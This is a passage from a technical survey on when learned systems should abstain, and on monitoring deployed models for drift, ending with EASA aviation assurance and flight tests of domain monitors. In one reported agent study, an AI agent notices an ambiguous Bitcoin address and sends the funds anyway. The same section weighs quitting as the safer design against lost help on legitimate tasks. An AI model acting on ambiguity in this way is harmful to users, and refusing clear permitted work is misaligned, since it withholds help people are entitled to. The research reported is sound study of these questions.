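A robot that copies an expert can reach unfamiliar situations partway through a task. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to this setting. The learner sees the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the situations in the new one, just as dashcam footage shows the road but not the steering. The learner follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and stops as soon as any of a small set of rival policies would act differently.

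The robot provably stops only rarely in the training environment and, until it stops in the new one, does almost as well as the expert. Applying Rejectron separately at every step would also work, but the data requirement in that analysis grows with the square of the number of steps. The data requirement for the robot's method does not depend on the number of steps if the possible total cost and the complexity of the policies stay fixed.

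*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that keeps learning while it works and must avoid even one irreparable mistake. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the right action for that situation. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's score is the product of these probabilities. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor.

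The analysis assumes that the mentor's advice carries over between similar situations. If the mentor would choose action a′ in situation x′, then taking a′ in situation x, instead of the mentor's choice for x, raises the risk of catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose situations are numbers from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each section. With L = 1, a wrong action causes catastrophe with probability at most 1 in 20,000. An agent that asks for help 1,000 times in a million steps learns about at most 1,000 sections and must guess in the rest. It will make about 450,000 mistakes with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, so its chance of survival is about e⁻¹¹, while the mentor would certainly have survived. Plaut and colleagues prove that,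 in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking for help falls to zero eventually does this badly.

They therefore also assume that the mentor follows a policy from a known family that is simple enough to learn. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. The agent asks for help at random moments and whenever the proposed action is unlike anything the mentor has chosen in a similar situation. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As the number of steps grows, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero.

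The proven rates are slow, however. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)) after T steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound after a million steps is 10% when n = 1, but 72% when n = 10. The similarity check also depends on the agent's features. For example, if they do not represent the coin in CoinRun, two situations that need different actions can look identical, and the assumption about similar situations fails.

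A mentor may not always be available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with a safe default, such as doing nothing, that earns little reward but never causes a catastrophe. The agent's performance also approaches the best possible, but the proof needs stronger assumptions. Without a mentor, the agent can learn what an action does only by trying it.

### Language models that can quit

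A language model's next-token probabilities could serve as a confidence score. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2025), Plaut and two co-authors tested models on multiple-choice questions. They found that these probabilities match accuracy well after a model's initial training, but not after the later training that turns it into a chat assistant. Even in chat models, higher probabilities tend to go with correct answers.

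Suppose a chat model is right 85% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 99%, and 60% of the time when it gives 90%. Chow's rule with a threshold of 95% would accept the first group, and 15% of those answers would be wrong instead of the 1% implied by the model's probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure would still work, because it uses the probabilities only to rank the answers and measures the error rate on labelled cases.

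Agents that use tools need to detect when they should stop, as well as when an answer may be wrong. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as bank accounts and door locks. The requests were harmless but left out important details. Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

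Telling the agents that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. The score rose by 0.40 when the instructions said when they must quit, for instance if they could not rule out negative consequences. Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03. In one task, a user asked an agent to send all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. When the agent was only permitted to quit, it noticed the ambiguity and sent the money anyway, but with explicit instructions it stopped and asked the user.

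| Model | Safety: no quit option | Safety: permission | Safety: explicit instructions | Change in helpfulness with instructions | Tasks quit with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.14 | +0.06 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

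Quitting would probably reduce helpfulness more in ordinary use than the small average loss in the trial suggests. The tasks were designed to go wrong, and most models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness even without quitting, so quitting could not lower their scores much. The trial did not measure how often the agents would quit clear and safe tasks. The safety score also favors quitting by design, since an agent that stops before using any tool has taken no risky action. Still, the instructions are easy to add, and preventing the Bitcoin payment was a real benefit. Bonagiri and colleagues regard quitting as a crude first step and suggest that agents should learn to choose between asking a question, requesting permission and stopping.

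### What abstention costs

Someone has to handle each case on which a system abstains. At 1,000 scans a day, the hypothetical classifier's 15% abstention rate means 150 reviews. At five minutes each, they would take 12.5 hours of radiologist time a day, and a new scanner could suddenly multiply that workload.

The radiologists who review the declined scans also make mistakes. The classifier would have misread 32 of the 300 test scans it declined, or 10.7%. If the radiologists misread 5% of these difficult scans, they make 15 errors, and the total number of errors by classifier and radiologists falls from 40 to 23. If overwork raises their error rate to 12%, they make 36 errors, and the total rises to 44. The developers should therefore measure the combined error rate of the classifier and radiologists at a realistic workload.

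Abstentions can also fall unevenly on different groups. Suppose the classifier declines 70 of the 100 test scans from the old portable unit, but only 230 of the 1,900 from the main scanner. Patients scanned on the portable unit, who may be too ill to move, are then almost six times as likely to wait for a review. The classifier's answers on the other 30 portable scans may also be unreliable. If five of its eight remaining errors are among them, its error rate on those scans is 17%, compared with 0.47% across all answered scans.

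Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning to compensate for unrepresentative training data. Their example is commercial software that predicted a person's gender from a photograph and was highly inaccurate for people with dark skin. Declining to answer for those people would also harm them, so they recommend collecting more diverse data, even at greater expense, or in some cases not using machine learning at all.

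Stopping can be dangerous. Goel and colleagues' guarantee for imitation covers only what happens before the robot stops, so a self-driving car could satisfy it by stopping in the fast lane during a snowstorm. An agent that quits halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. Engineers need to check separately that the default action is safe wherever the system might stop.

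Where waiting is harmful but not catastrophic, developers can include the harm in the cost of abstaining. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a general form of Chow's rule in which this cost may differ from case to case. Suppose no radiologist is on duty at night and the delay adds 30 to the cost if the patient has the disease. The average cost of a review is then 2 + 30q, where q is again the probability of disease. The classifier should refer scans with a probability between 2% and 60% by day, but only those between about 2.9% and 8.6% at night, when it should treat anything higher as disease without waiting for the morning.

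## Monitoring a running system for falling performance

A system that abstains sensibly on individual cases can still get worse over time. A rise in its error rate from 2% to 4% is detectable only across many cases, so monitoring has to cover many cases. It also has to establish separately whether the inputs have changed, whether performance has fallen, and what caused the fall.

### Changed inputs and worse answers

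Tests for changed inputs are easy to run because they need no correct answers, but they are a poor guide to performance. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then tested it on records from each later half-year. Existing detection methods raised alarms over this period, but these were unnecessary because the model's performance hardly fell.

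Concept shift can lower performance without changing the inputs. If radiologists adopt a new guideline that reclassifies 3% of all scans from diseased to healthy, a classifier's error rate would rise from 2% to about 5%, even though the scans look the same as before.

### Betting against a healthy system

With new labels, a hospital could run an ordinary statistical test every week to see whether the error rate has risen above 2%. If each test uses fresh cases and has a 5% false alarm rate, a classifier whose error rate is still 2% has a 93% chance of triggering at least one false alarm in a year, since 1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93. If each test instead pools all the cases so far, the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, but it still grows. For a standard two-sided test of an average, it is about 19% after ten equally spaced checks and approaches 100% as the checks continue.

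An e-process is a running measure of evidence that the hospital can check after every case without inflating the false alarm rate. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, build one as a betting game. A gambler starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that the expected loss is at most ε. After t cases the gambler's wealth is

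M_t = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × … × (1 + λ_t(z_t − ε)),

where zᵢ is the loss on case i (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer) and λᵢ is the stake. The stake can depend on earlier cases but not on case i, and must be between 0 and 1/ε so that the wealth never becomes negative.

If the claim is true, the wealth does not rise on average, whatever stakes are chosen. A hospital that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life, as in the martingale test for novel inputs. This guarantee holds however the population changes, as long as the expected loss on each case, given the earlier ones, stays at or below ε.

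Suppose the hospital wants to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%. It sets ε = 0.02 and uses a constant stake of 1.02, so each error doubles the wealth and each correct answer reduces it by about 2%. At an error rate of 2%, the gains and losses balance on average. At 4%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of

0.04 ln 2 + 0.96 ln 0.98 ≈ 0.0079

per case. (The calculation uses the unrounded factor, 0.9796.) The alarm requires the logarithm to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 380 labelled cases on average. The exact average is nearer 410, because the last error usually carries the wealth past 20.

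The best stake depends on the size of the change. With a stake of 1.02, detecting a rise to 10% takes about 60 cases, but detecting a rise to 3% takes about 3,800. Halving the stake reduces the wait to about 1,350 cases for a rise to 3%, but increases it to about 470 for a rise to 4%. Practical methods therefore adjust the stake as losses come in.

A long period of good performance also delays detection. After 1,000 cases at a 2% error rate, the wealth has typically fallen to about 0.002, and a rise to 4% then takes nearly 1,200 more cases to detect. The hospital could restart the game every quarter, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% allowance among four quarters raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 80. An error rate of 4% from the start of a quarter then takes about 550 cases to detect on average.

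Timans and colleagues point out that adaptive conformal inference adds up the same differences between loss and target. That method uses the total to adjust the size of its prediction sets, whereas a monitor uses the accumulated evidence to decide when to raise an alarm.

### Tracking the error rate with many labels or few

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) developed a test for the running risk, which is the average risk since release. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe it as a comparison of two bounds. The monitor raises an alarm when

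L_t > U₀ + tolerance,

where U₀ is an upper bound on the risk before release and L_t is a lower bound on the running risk that holds at all times simultaneously. For the invented classifier, U₀ is 2.6%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the alarm sounds once the data show that the average error rate since release exceeds 3.6%. The test assumes that the labelled cases are independent random draws from the current population, but allows that population to change in any way.

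The running risk responds slowly to a late change. If the classifier's error rate rises from 2% to 4% after 10,000 cases, the average since release takes another 40,000 cases to reach 3.6%. Zhang and colleagues chose this measure to detect persistent deterioration. A hospital that wants to catch a recent change needs a test of the current risk, such as the betting game, or a running average that restarts regularly.

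Zhang and colleagues extend the test to settings with few labels by using a second model to predict the missing ones. The basic estimate of the risk at each step is

(average predicted loss on unlabelled cases) + (average of true loss minus predicted loss on labelled cases).

Suppose the invented classifier disagrees with a second model's labels on 5% of 1,500 unlabelled scans. On another 100 scans, which radiologists have labelled, it disagrees with the second model on four and with the radiologists on three. The estimated error rate is 5% + (3% − 4%) = 4%. This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, because the labelled scans correct for the model's bias. A poor model only makes the estimate noisier, and the full method gives the predicted labels less weight when they are uninformative. The labelled and unlabelled scans must still come from the same population.

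In the experiments, each time step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. As noise gradually degraded the images given to a classifier, its running risk passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the labelled cases did so at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm during the test. In a test where a language model began to receive harder questions, its running risk passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor using only labelled cases at about step 530. With GPT-4.1, the strongest labelling model tried, the alarm came at about step 450 on average. The permitted false alarm rate was 25%, and a lower rate would make these delays longer.

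### Monitoring without new labels

The error rate can be estimated from unlabelled cases only if some assumption links the old population to the new one. Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first model's errors, then track the predicted errors over time. This works if the second model still predicts errors well after a shift. Zhang and colleagues object that the calibration assumptions behind such methods are hard to check, and that the methods typically need many cases.

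Nguyen and colleagues' method, D3M, instead monitors disagreement between predictions. It trains a classifier whose last layer represents uncertainty about its weights, so developers can draw many slightly different sets of predictions from it. They take a batch of familiar cases, measure how often each set disagrees with the main classifier's answers, and record the highest rate. They repeat this on many batches to learn how high that rate normally gets. In operation, D3M calculates the highest disagreement rate for a batch of unlabelled cases and raises an alarm if that rate would be unusually high for familiar data.

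The table compares D3M with two other methods on shifts known to reduce accuracy, at a nominal false alarm rate of 10%. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the original training data and retrains networks during monitoring. The two-sample test trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

| Harmful shifts detected from 50 unlabelled cases | D3M | Detectron | Two-sample test |
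|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 69% | 82% | 98% |
| Newly collected CIFAR-10 images | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Tissue images from different hospitals | 99% | 96% | 59% |

D3M's advantage is that it needs no training data after release, but its results were unstable. On the heart records, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. It also needs careful tuning, because one of its settings can make it raise an alarm on every batch, including familiar ones.

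D3M's guarantee assumes that harmful shifts make plausible models disagree. If no version of the classifier has learned the feature that matters, as with the missing coin in CoinRun, they may all agree on the same wrong answer. Suppose two versions of a two-answer classifier each misread 6% of scans, including 4% that both misread. Each is wrong alone on 2%, so they disagree on only 4% of scans, and the disagreement rate understates each version's error rate. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that versions with the same design and training data are especially likely to share errors.

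Other methods estimate the error rate from the classifier's confidence. The simplest, average confidence, takes the mean of one minus the largest predicted probability. If the classifier is 97% confident on average, the estimated error rate is 3%. Average thresholded confidence uses old labelled cases to choose a cut-off, so that the share of cases below it matches the error rate on those cases. Suppose the invented classifier errs on 2% of old scans, and 2% of old scans have a confidence below 0.6. The cut-off is then 0.6, and if 5% of new scans fall below it, the estimated error rate is 5%. Both methods assume that the same input still has the same correct answer, and that the relationship between confidence and correctness is the same after the shift. Networks tend to become overconfident on shifted data, so the estimated error rates are often too low.

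Zang and colleagues show why average confidence can fail badly. It measures the distance from the predicted probabilities to the classifier's own answers, which is the smallest distance to any set of answers. Their alternative measures the distance from the predicted probabilities to a set of labels with the same mix of classes as the training data.

For example, suppose 10% of patients are ill, but a new scanner makes the invented classifier flag 30% of scans, always with 97% confidence in its answer. The error rate estimated from average confidence is still 3%, but at least 20% of the answers must be wrong because only 10% of patients are ill. The alternative matches that 20% to the opposite label, counting each as 0.97 of an error, and gives an estimate of 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 97% ≈ 22%.

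Zang and colleagues report that this approach consistently beat the other label-free methods they tested on measured radar data. It assumes that the mix of classes has not changed. If the share of ill patients had really risen to 30%, the classifier might still be right 97% of the time, but the estimate would remain 22%.

### Finding the cause

The right response to a fall in performance depends on its cause. A change in the population may call for retraining, while a broken data pipeline needs repair. To help identify the cause, Prinster and colleagues (2025) add weights to the martingale test based on conformal p-values. The weights account for mild covariate shift, so evidence builds up mainly when the correct answers change or the new inputs lie far outside the old range. A separate test on the inputs alone helps distinguish these two causes. The method needs labels and accurate weights.

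Faulty data can look the same as a change in the population. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity might fall because customers are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It might also fall because the software failed to match customers with their listening records and entered zeros, which doesn't change their risk of leaving.

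They tested two ways of estimating performance without new labels. One assumes that the population has changed and reweights the old customers. The other assumes that only the recorded values have changed and keeps the old outcomes. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of departing customers the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

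| Actual change | Error if nothing is assumed to have changed | Error if the population is assumed to have changed | Error if the data are assumed to be faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records fail to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was right. When both changes occurred, both methods did worse than assuming no change. Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both changes on old, labelled data. If the system's logs show that matching has failed for half of current customers, they set the activity records of a random half of the old customers to zero. They reweight the old customers to match the current population, using only features the fault has not affected, such as age. They then run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.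 To find out how much a repair would help, they undo one fault and score the model again.

Across 12 public datasets with simulated missing values, this reduced the average error in the estimated F1 score to 2.6 percentage points, from 4.0 with reweighting alone and 4.8 with no correction. The main experiments assumed that engineers had already identified every fault. When four faults occurred together, the estimates became less accurate as more of the faults went unidentified.

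A 12-week simulation of the streaming model shows how such tests could guide repairs. In week 6, the software failed to find many customers' profiles, but fixing this would have helped very little. Correcting the payment categories would have helped most. In week 12, restoring out-of-date activity records would have lowered the F1 score. The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled from the week before. The simulated faults had not caused that fall, and the team did not establish its cause.

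### Agents and learned certificates

Sequential tests can also monitor a single long task. Many AI agents work alongside a verifier, a model that scores each step for how likely the task is to succeed. Stopping whenever the score falls below a fixed level causes the same problem as repeated testing, because a long successful task offers many chances for one low score. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, instead calculate after each step

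M_t = P(scores so far | task fails) / P(scores so far | task succeeds).

If these probabilities were known exactly, M_t would be an e-process against the hypothesis that the task will succeed. Sadhuka and colleagues have to estimate them from past tasks, so they don't rely on the usual threshold. Instead, they take a separate group of successful tasks, record the highest value M_t reaches in each, and use a binomial calculation to set the threshold near the top of these values. With their settings, a 5% false alarm rate requires at least 116 successful tasks. A few hundred calibration tasks in total worked well in their tests.

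With a permitted false alarm rate of 40%, the method caught 78% of failing tasks and wrongly stopped 31% of successful ones on a set of questions that require several facts. Using the verifier's score directly caught 84% of failing tasks but wrongly stopped 60% of successful ones. On mathematics problems, stopping doubtful attempts early reduced token use by 16% and lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. The guarantee assumes that new successful tasks resemble those used to set the threshold. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that statistical certification also does not protect against an adversary who adapts after the system is certified.

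For robots and other controlled systems, Cao and colleagues use a betting game to check whether a learned barrier certificate still holds. The certificate requires that its value B does not rise on average, so the gambler bets on increases:

M_{t+1} = M_t × (1 + λ_t(B(x_{t+1}) − B(x_t))).

The simplest stake, 1/B(x_t), makes the wealth equal to the current value of B divided by its starting value. For the cart on the platform, B doubles with each step towards the edge. If the cart starts seven steps away, the wealth first exceeds 20 when the cart is two steps from the edge. If it starts four steps away, the wealth is only 16 when the cart goes over, so the alarm never sounds.

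Cao and colleagues' own method raises the stake after recent increases in B and stops betting after recent decreases. They tested it on a robot arm with faults such as rotated movement commands. Without intervention, the arm left its safe workspace in 83 of 180 runs. Stopping the arm at the alarm reduced this to 40 runs with the ordinary threshold and 19 with a threshold that was lower early in each run. The lower threshold also raised the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%.

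An alarm is evidence against the certificate, but it does not show that danger is near. In one simulated system with an added disturbance, the alarm went off in 47% of runs, although none left the safe region.

### Missing and altered labels

A monitor that uses labels can still give misleading results if the system affects which cases get labelled. In its test, the invented classifier caught 180 of 200 ill patients and wrongly flagged 20 healthy ones. Suppose that in use only flagged patients have a biopsy. The hospital then finds that 20 of 200 flagged patients, or 10%, are healthy. If the classifier starts to miss twice as many ill patients, it catches 160, and 20 of the 180 flagged patients, or 11%, are healthy. The rate barely changes because nobody checks the ill patients the classifier misses. To detect the drop in performance, the hospital has to check a random sample of all patients,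 including those not flagged.

The system's decisions can also change the outcome it predicts. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics in time, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the records will show a false alarm. The model therefore appears worse as its alerts prevent more cases. Timans and colleagues cite the argument that an effective model should change the world around it, so some distribution shift is a sign of success. Hospitals could record which treatments followed each alert, but they would still have to estimate what would have happened without those treatments.

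### Harm before the alarm

Labels often arrive late. In the streaming example, it took 37 days to learn whether a customer had left, and a lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults. Late labels don't necessarily invalidate an e-process, but they delay its alarm. The hospital should place its bets in the order of the scans, not the diagnoses, because the cases diagnosed fastest may be unusually easy or severe.

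Suppose the invented classifier reads 1,000 scans a day and its error rate rises from 2% to 4%, which adds 20 errors a day. If the hospital obtains biopsy results for a random 20 scans a day, it needs about 20 days of cases to detect the rise. If each result takes 60 days, the alarm comes after about 80 days and 1,600 extra errors. Obtaining biopsy results for 100 scans a day would shorten the wait only to about 64 days. If radiologists instead reread a random 100 scans each day and reported the next morning, the alarm would come after about five days and 100 extra errors. Their readings would contain some mistakes, which the hospital could correct for later with the biopsy results.

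Some failures happen too fast for any sequential test. In several of Cao and colleagues' robot runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up for an alarm. For these failures, engineers need protection that does not depend on statistical evidence, such as a hard limit on the arm's movement.

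## Putting the pieces together in aviation and medicine

An authority that has to approve a system wants to know how often it will fail in use. A held-out test estimates this rate only for familiar inputs, and a novelty detector catches only some of the unfamiliar ones. To combine the two, developers start from the operational design domain, the written description of the conditions under which the system should work.

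### Adding up the risk

Once the developers have written down the domain, they need three numbers: the failure rate r inside it, the share q of inputs that will come from outside it, and the share m of those inputs that the detector will miss. If the system hands every detected input to a safe fallback, the overall failure rate is at most

(1 − q)r + qm.

The formula counts every missed input as a failure.

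Suppose a system fails on one in 100,000 inputs inside its domain, one input in 1,000 is novel, and the detector misses 30% of the novel ones. If every missed novel input causes a failure, these add 0.001 × 0.3, or 30 failures per 100,000 inputs, for a total of about 31. Eliminating failures inside the domain would lower the total only to 30, while halving the detector's miss rate would lower it to about 16.

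Counting every miss as a failure is pessimistic for some kinds of novelty. For example, a vision system may still recognize a runway in light mist. If only one missed input in 30 led to a failure, the two contributions would be equal. But a system that reads medical scans will always be wrong when the disease is not among its possible answers.

For the invented scan classifier, by contrast, missed novelty adds little to the 2.6% bound on the error rate. If one scan in 1,000 is novel and the detector misses 60% of those, the misses add only 0.06 percentage points. Novelty therefore matters most where failures on familiar inputs are very rare, as they have to be in aviation, or where novel inputs are common. If 5% of scans were novel, the same detector's misses would add three percentage points.

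The three numbers are estimates, and a cautious case uses an upper bound for each. By the rule of three, showing that r is at most one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 failure-free trials. To estimate q, experts could review a random 10,000 inputs from operation, because the detector's own count leaves out the novel inputs it missed. If they find ten novel inputs, the 95% upper bound on q is 0.17%. If the detector misses 30 of 100 novel examples in a test, the upper bound on m is about 38%. Together these bounds give a failure rate of at most 66 per 100,000, about twice the first estimate, with only 85% confidence because each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong.

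The 38% is the hardest figure to defend. It applies to future novel inputs only if they resemble the 100 examples.

### What European aviation rules ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began working on these questions with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software. Their first joint study, in 2020, examined how developers could give performance guarantees for neural networks. The follow-up, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), describes checking that inputs fit the distribution identified during development as "an essential prerequisite" for such guarantees. It also requires developers to show that a guarantee still holds when the network moves from the development computer to the aircraft's hardware, which is sensible because a change in numerical precision alone can invalidate a calibrated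 threshold.

EASA turned this work into a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA described the paper as a first set of usable objectives, without the force of definitive guidance. One objective is a quantified generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a model may do on new inputs than on its training data. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, go through the objectives that concern the domain and its monitoring. A developer should:

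- define the parameters of the model's domain, with their ranges and distributions, and trace them to the operating conditions of the whole system;
- build in a way to check that inputs stay within those ranges and distributions, and to detect out-of-distribution data;
- monitor whether the outputs stay within the specified performance and confidence limits;
- record enough data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards;
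- warn the user about unsafe operating conditions in time to act;
- add a separate layer of protection if the other measures leave too much risk.

These objectives cover most of the terms in the failure calculation, but they don't set a figure for missed novel inputs, and they leave the method to the developer. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a procedure for defining the domain because EASA gives developers no further guidance on this.

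EASA took the next step towards binding rules on 10 November 2025, when it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment. According to EASA, the notice responds to the European Union's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would write this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

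In June 2026 the agency also released a third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). NPA 2025-07 was still a proposal in September, when EASA (2026) presented it to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The agency suggested that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage drift, falling performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. That same week, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains.

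### Flight tests of a domain monitor

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested a domain monitor in flight in October 2022. A six-rotor drone stood in for an air taxi approaching its landing site. A neural network searched the camera images for people so the aircraft could abort the landing if anyone was in the way. The team used mannequins to avoid flying over real people.

The operation allowed altitudes up to 100 metres and speeds up to 15 metres per second, but the network's domain was limited to altitudes of 20 to 50 metres and speeds up to 10 metres per second. The camera also had to be within 10 degrees of vertical and the drone inside a virtual fence around the airfield. The fence kept the background fairly uniform, because trees, cars and houses would have made detection harder. The team based the network's limits on the available training data and engineering judgement.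 An onboard monitor compared position, speed and camera angle with these limits and showed the result to an operator on the ground.

Six of the 12 flights deliberately broke at least one limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The flights produced 6,993 images, and the team labelled a random 587 of them.

| | All labelled images | Images inside the domain |
|---|---|---|
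| Share of mannequins the network found | 51% | 87% |
| Share of its detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |

The improvement shows that the limits separated easy conditions from hard ones. It cannot be used to estimate how often a real air taxi would leave the domain, because the team planned the violations.

Even inside the domain, the network missed 13% of the mannequins. It can process up to 15 images a second, so six images of the same person would take less than half a second. If its errors were independent from one image to the next, the chance of missing the person in all six would be about one in 200,000. But successive images are almost identical, so the real chance would be much higher.

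The team also simulated a faulty sensor by sticking three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) hardly changed, but the share of pixels on an edge was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the others. A threshold anywhere between these values would have caught every blurred image without a false alarm. The test covered only one severe fault on one flight, so it does not give a miss rate for other faults.

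The monitor had no connection to the autopilot, so the flights did not test whether an automatic response would have come in time.

### Three kinds of monitor for landing

A domain monitor based on altitude and speed can't detect an unfamiliar runway. Dario, Chevenier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, therefore compared three monitors on one task, finding the runway in an image taken during landing. They trained a small detection network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images, counting badly placed boxes as errors.

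The domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles lay within a normal landing approach. The input monitor flagged images with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy or edge content compared with the training images. The model monitor flagged values near the network's output that were outside the ranges typical of correct detections. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published figures, give the error rate among the accepted images and the errors that a monitor would have caught by rejecting the same number of images at random.

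| Monitor | Errors caught (% of all images) | Correct answers rejected (% of all images) | Error rate on accepted images | Errors caught by random rejection (% of all images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% | 0 |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% | 4.1 |
| Input | 4.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% | 3.9 |
| Model | 4.0 | 6.6 | 18.1% | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 17.7% | 8.2 |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they caught almost half of the errors. But they rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 8.2 of the 9.7 percentage points of error they caught. Only the model monitor did clearly better than chance. The accepted images still had an error rate of 17.7%, so a pilot who trusted the system whenever it gave an answer would have gained very little from the monitors.

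The input monitor rejected images much more often when they were corrupted. With medium defocus blur, it caught every error by rejecting every image. In the heaviest fog, it caught 96% of the errors but rejected 95% of the images, even though the network was still right on 71% of them. With medium frosted-glass blur, it missed 85% of the errors. The model monitor, which had been the most efficient on ordinary images, caught only 6% of the errors under the heaviest noise.

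Dario and colleagues conclude that the rate of needless rejections is still too high for safety-critical use. They tested simple versions of each monitor on single images, without real footage, so more advanced versions may do considerably better. They also trained and tested on different runways, which makes the 20.2% more credible than an error rate from a random split of similar images.

### Deriving a domain from recorded data

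Engineers can list limits on altitude and speed fairly easily, but safe combinations of conditions are harder to write down. A speed that is safe in clear weather may be unsafe in fog. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) instead build the operating domain from conditions that a system has already encountered.

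Each recorded condition xᵢ gets a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which is 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines them into one score,

α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ(1 − αᵢ(x)),

and treats x as inside the domain if the score reaches a threshold. If two recorded conditions give a new one scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Split conformal calibration on held-out records sets the threshold, so that it wrongly excludes at most, say, 10% of future conditions like the recorded ones. If engineers also have examples of conditions that must stay outside, the method narrows the nearby functions until the score at each of those examples is low enough.

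Christensen and colleagues tested this on two experimental collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, whose correct domains they already knew. With the threshold set to limit wrongful exclusions to 10%, more than 99% of the conditions the method accepted were inside the domain. But it accepted only 59% of the valid test conditions for the system that advises on climbing and descending, and 46% for the one that advises on turning. These rates don't contradict the 10% limit, because it applies to conditions distributed like the recorded ones, and many of the test conditions came from parts of the domain that the recorded data didn't cover.

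The method works better than drawing the tightest convex boundary around the data. With a region removed from the middle of the climb-and-descend data, the convex boundary still accepted 55% of test points there. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when given examples from that region labeled as outside.

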